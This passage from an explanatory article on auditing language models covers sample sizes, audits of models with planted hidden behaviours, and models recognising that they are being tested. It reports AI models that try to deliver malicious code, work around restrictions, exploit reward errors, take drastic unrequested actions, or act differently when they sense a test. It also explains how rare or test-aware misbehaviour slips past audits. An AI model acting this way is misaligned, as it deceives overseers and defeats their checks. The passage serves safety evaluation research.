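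An input counts toward the effective sample size only if it could have revealed the failure. If the auditor fears that the new model will treat dangerous requests as harmless, and a third of a stratum's 900 inputs are dangerous requests, the effective sample size for that stratum is 300.

Probe inputs must also give the model a real opportunity to fail. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical barriers to an attack. Anthropic's Opus 5, which tried in 1% of runs, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Both rates are close to zero, but GPT-5.5's is weaker evidence of restraint, since that model might attack more often where attacking is easier.

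Some failures are too rare for any practical audit to find reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes about 4,100 audit sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. Monitoring of the company's internal use found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a behaviour occurred in exactly 0.01% of inputs, 4,100 independent inputs would have only a 34% chance of including it. The real chance could be higher because many scenarios were designed to provoke trouble, but reusing scenarios lowers it because sessions from the same scenario are not independent.

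Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well. It also says a model could exploit this by taking a harmful action so rarely that it would appear a few times in large-scale use but never in a smaller test. Monitoring after release has to cover failures this rare.

### Holding out families and searching for disagreements

The auditor divides each stratum into families of inputs that share, for example, a template, author or language, and doesn't examine some of the families until the layer, landmarks and thresholds are final, as when testing an activation classifier. Without this step, an audit can look reliable and then fail on new datasets, as happened with the classifiers of harmful requests that Wang and colleagues tested.

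The strata contain only the problems the auditor thought of, so the next step is to search for others. The auditor can run both models on a large pool of unlabelled requests, pick those on which their verdicts differ, and ask people which verdict is right. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers use such disagreements to design controlled experiments that reveal their cause. If many of the disputed requests contain tables, for instance, the auditor can write the same requests with and without a table and use these pairs as a new family in the next audit.

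Inputs from the search must stay out of the strata's scores, because the auditor selected them for disagreement.

### Retrained copies and planted differences

An agreement of 0.86 could be poor or as high as anyone should expect. To find out which, the auditor can retrain the reference on the same data from different starting weights and score these copies against the original on every stratum. If the copies score between 0.84 and 0.90 on long agent tasks, a new model's 0.86 there is within normal variation.

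Normal variation can still be unsafe. If the copies often disagree with the original about dangerous requests, the training data and method do not reliably produce the concept the auditor wants to rely on. Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute than full retraining, but the copies then share most of their training history and will probably vary less than fully retrained ones. When the reference is a group of people, a second group can replace the copies.

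A planted difference tests whether the probe set could have revealed a problem. Someone trains a copy of the reference model to treat one kind of dangerous request as harmless, then gives it to auditors who do not know what changed. This applies model recovery to an audit. The auditors should also receive some unaltered copies, because a method that reports a problem in every model would also find every planted difference.

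### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams that did not know about this objective then investigated the model. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This shows that auditors can discover an objective without being told what to look for, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

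Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. A language model then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It was told that each version had a planted behaviour, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

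| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

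The three most successful methods used a second language model to write a wide range of inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat, so varying the inputs helped more than the techniques alone. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped on some models, but none did as well overall as these three methods.

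A probe set can make one behaviour easier to find and another harder. When given transcripts from Petri's default scenarios, the investigator identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the transcripts. But it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and were not designed to cover every worrying behaviour.

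The success rate also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When models had learned it from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, continuing varied texts worked in 86.6% of attempts. The gain was much smaller when models had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared with stronger training against confession. An auditor who plants behaviours in only one way could therefore greatly overestimate what the audit can detect.

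These rates help to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect the behaviour 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.42}{0.10\times 0.42+0.90}\approx 4.5\%.$$

With a detection rate of 35.5%, the probability falls only to 6.7%. A behaviour that arose by accident may be easier or harder to find than a planted one, so both figures are rough.

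### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. Recognition is then a confound, because the audit inputs differ from real ones in a feature that affects the result. Let $r$ be the share of audit inputs that the model recognises as tests. If its failure rate is $m_{\text{test}}$ on those and $m_{\text{real}}$ on the others, the audit measures

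$$m_{\text{audit}} = r\,m_{\text{test}} + (1-r)\,m_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose a model fails on 10% of the inputs it takes to be real, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 80% of the audit inputs. The audit then finds a failure rate of 2%. If a similar audit finds no failures in 300 inputs, only the 60 unrecognised ones are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the real failure rate is about 5% instead of 1%. This limit still assumes that the unrecognised inputs are otherwise typical.

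Current models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. A model's internal activity may also reflect the distinction. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a classifier applied to the activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

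The choice of inputs affects the measurement. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings, and mixing conversations from several models could change which judge ranked highest. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a model's test transcripts with real transcripts from the same family of models.

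Laboratories also count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic noted in the Mythos 5 system card that the model did not always say so when it was aware that it might be in a test.

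In a later experiment, for example, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into sentences to examine an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a long simulated conversation with a lonely user. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, and the model behaved well, but the translations repeatedly described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring. The translations may be wrong, but they suggest that counting only the suspicions a model states underestimates how often it suspects it is being tested. Asking the model directly probably gives something closer to an upper limit, since it may be able to recognise a test when asked even if it hadn't thought about it before.

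Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, which shows that such a change is possible. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users.

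Uncertainty about whether a model recognises a test can prevent auditors from explaining an improvement. In the 100 cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models were better aligned or better at recognising the test.

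A model may also behave worse if it believes its situation isn't real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate in real use could be lower. Auditors still should not dismiss such failures, because a model can be wrong about whether its situation is real. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

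### What realistic inputs can fix

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment may look artificial, for instance because a simulated tool returns implausible results, or the task itself may be suspicious, because few people ask a model to do research on limiting its own autonomy. To separate the two, they took summaries of tasks from UK AISI's real use of a coding assistant and ran them in a simulation that closely copied the assistant's tools and instructions. The best model could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models they tested could still recognise that the sabotage scenarios looked more like tests than real use did.

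Realistic inputs can remove much of a model's suspicion that comes from the environment, but not the suspicion that comes from an unusual task. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not matter if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. That argument doesn't cover dangerous situations that no deployed model has yet faced.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Petri's simulations more convincing. At each step the simulator drafted four possible messages or tool results. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft, the simulator revised it twice, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. They then measured how often the tested model judged an audit transcript to be more realistic than a real one. This would happen half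 the time if the model couldn't tell them apart.

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With revised drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The audits became more realistic but were still easy to recognise. They also drifted from the situations the auditor had asked for, especially with GPT-5.5.

Realism also changed which failures appeared. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with similar harm when it came up gradually in routine work. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's earlier failures were drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. Blunt orders had triggered these actions, and the realistic audits no longer contained such orders. Its lower score doesn't show that it would behave well if given one.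 Auditors should score blunt and realistic versions separately because they test different things.

For each stratum, the auditor should report the result alongside how well the model can distinguish the audit inputs from real ones. Sometimes the auditor should conclude that the audit cannot answer the question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

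### Published or secret inputs, and breadth or depth

Publishing the probe inputs lets others repeat the audit and find confounds in it. But developers can then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a later model may recognise them. Keeping the inputs secret avoids this, though outsiders then have to trust the auditor.

One compromise is to publish the strata definitions, the scoring rules and a few examples from each family, while an independent body keeps the final families private. After the decision, that body could publish them and write new ones for the next model. This is a proposal, and no experiment has shown how quickly published audit inputs lose their value. Li and colleagues take a related approach by publishing their transcripts but designing the collection so that others can replace them.

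Even secret inputs go out of date as models improve. Anthropic found that some of its training environments rewarded models for bypassing login screens or looking for answer files. Its earlier checks had missed these opportunities, partly because they used older models not capable enough to find them. An auditor should likewise rerun old families of inputs with each new model and check that they still test what they were meant to.

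An auditor with a fixed budget must also choose between many short sessions and a few long ones. With 7,050 turns, the auditor could run 235 sessions of 30 turns or 30 sessions of 235 turns. The short sessions would probably reveal a failure that occurs in 1 of every 78 situations, while the long ones would probably reveal only failures that occur in at least 1 of every 10. However, the short sessions can't reveal a failure that begins after the hundredth turn, no matter how many the auditor runs.

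Ahlqvist and colleagues compared two ways to use extra computation on the same scenario. The simulator either went back and tried other approaches, for a total of 235 turns, or made a single attempt of 30 turns with each turn made more realistic. Trying more approaches produced more concerning behaviour, but the worst attempts were far less realistic. The researchers favour more attempts to find as much misbehaviour as possible, and realism if the auditor suspects that the model behaves well only in tests. It makes sense to cover every stratum with short sessions first, then use the remaining budget for long sessions on the worst strata and on failures that need time to develop.

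### Reporting every stratum

The invented audit of the new chatbot model used 6,000 inputs. The auditor also scored five retrained copies of the earlier model:

| Stratum | Share of inputs | Agreement of the retrained copies | Agreement of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 40% | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Situations where danger matters | 30% | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Matched pairs | 15% | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.87 |
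| Long agent tasks | 10% | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar languages and formats | 5% | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.35 |

The new model's weighted average is

$$0.40(0.90)+0.30(0.88)+0.15(0.87)+0.10(0.86)+0.05(0.35)=0.858.$$

On unfamiliar languages and formats, the new model agreed with the earlier one on only 105 of 300 inputs, a rate of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval is 0.30 to 0.40, which includes the 0.33 expected from guessing. Yet the average score looks like that of a model that does about equally well everywhere, and it would still have been 0.84 if the two models had agreed on none of these inputs.

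Different weights would change the average without making it more informative. Anthropic similarly warns that some scores in its own audit depend so much on the mix of scenarios that they are useful mainly for comparing models. Agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors, so the auditor should separately count the dangerous inputs that the new model grouped with harmless ones.

The lowest score among many small strata can be low by chance. With 20 strata of 25 inputs each and a true agreement of 0.90 in all of them, the lowest score would average about 0.78. The auditor should retest the lowest-scoring stratum on fresh inputs. Chance cannot explain a score of 0.35 on 300 independent inputs, but it is still worth finding out whether the languages or the formats caused it.

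People then have to judge the disagreements. Suppose reviewers who know the languages and formats find that the earlier model was right in 180 of the 195 cases. Suppose also that the audit caught seven of eight planted differences, and that the new model could easily tell the simulated agent tasks from real ones. The auditor could then write:

> On ordinary requests, safety-relevant situations and matched pairs from the listed sources, the new model agreed with the earlier one about as often as retrained copies do. It also did so on simulated agent tasks, but it could recognise those as tests, so that result is weaker evidence about real tasks. On unfamiliar languages and formats, it did no better than guessing, and most of the disagreements were its own errors. The audit missed one of eight planted differences and could not rule out failures rarer than the stated limits.

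The original claim covered every language the company supports, so it is false. The company could block the inputs on which the model fails, if it can identify them reliably, or it could retrain the model and repeat the audit. The repeat audit would need new families of unfamiliar inputs, because the developers will have used the old ones to fix the problem.
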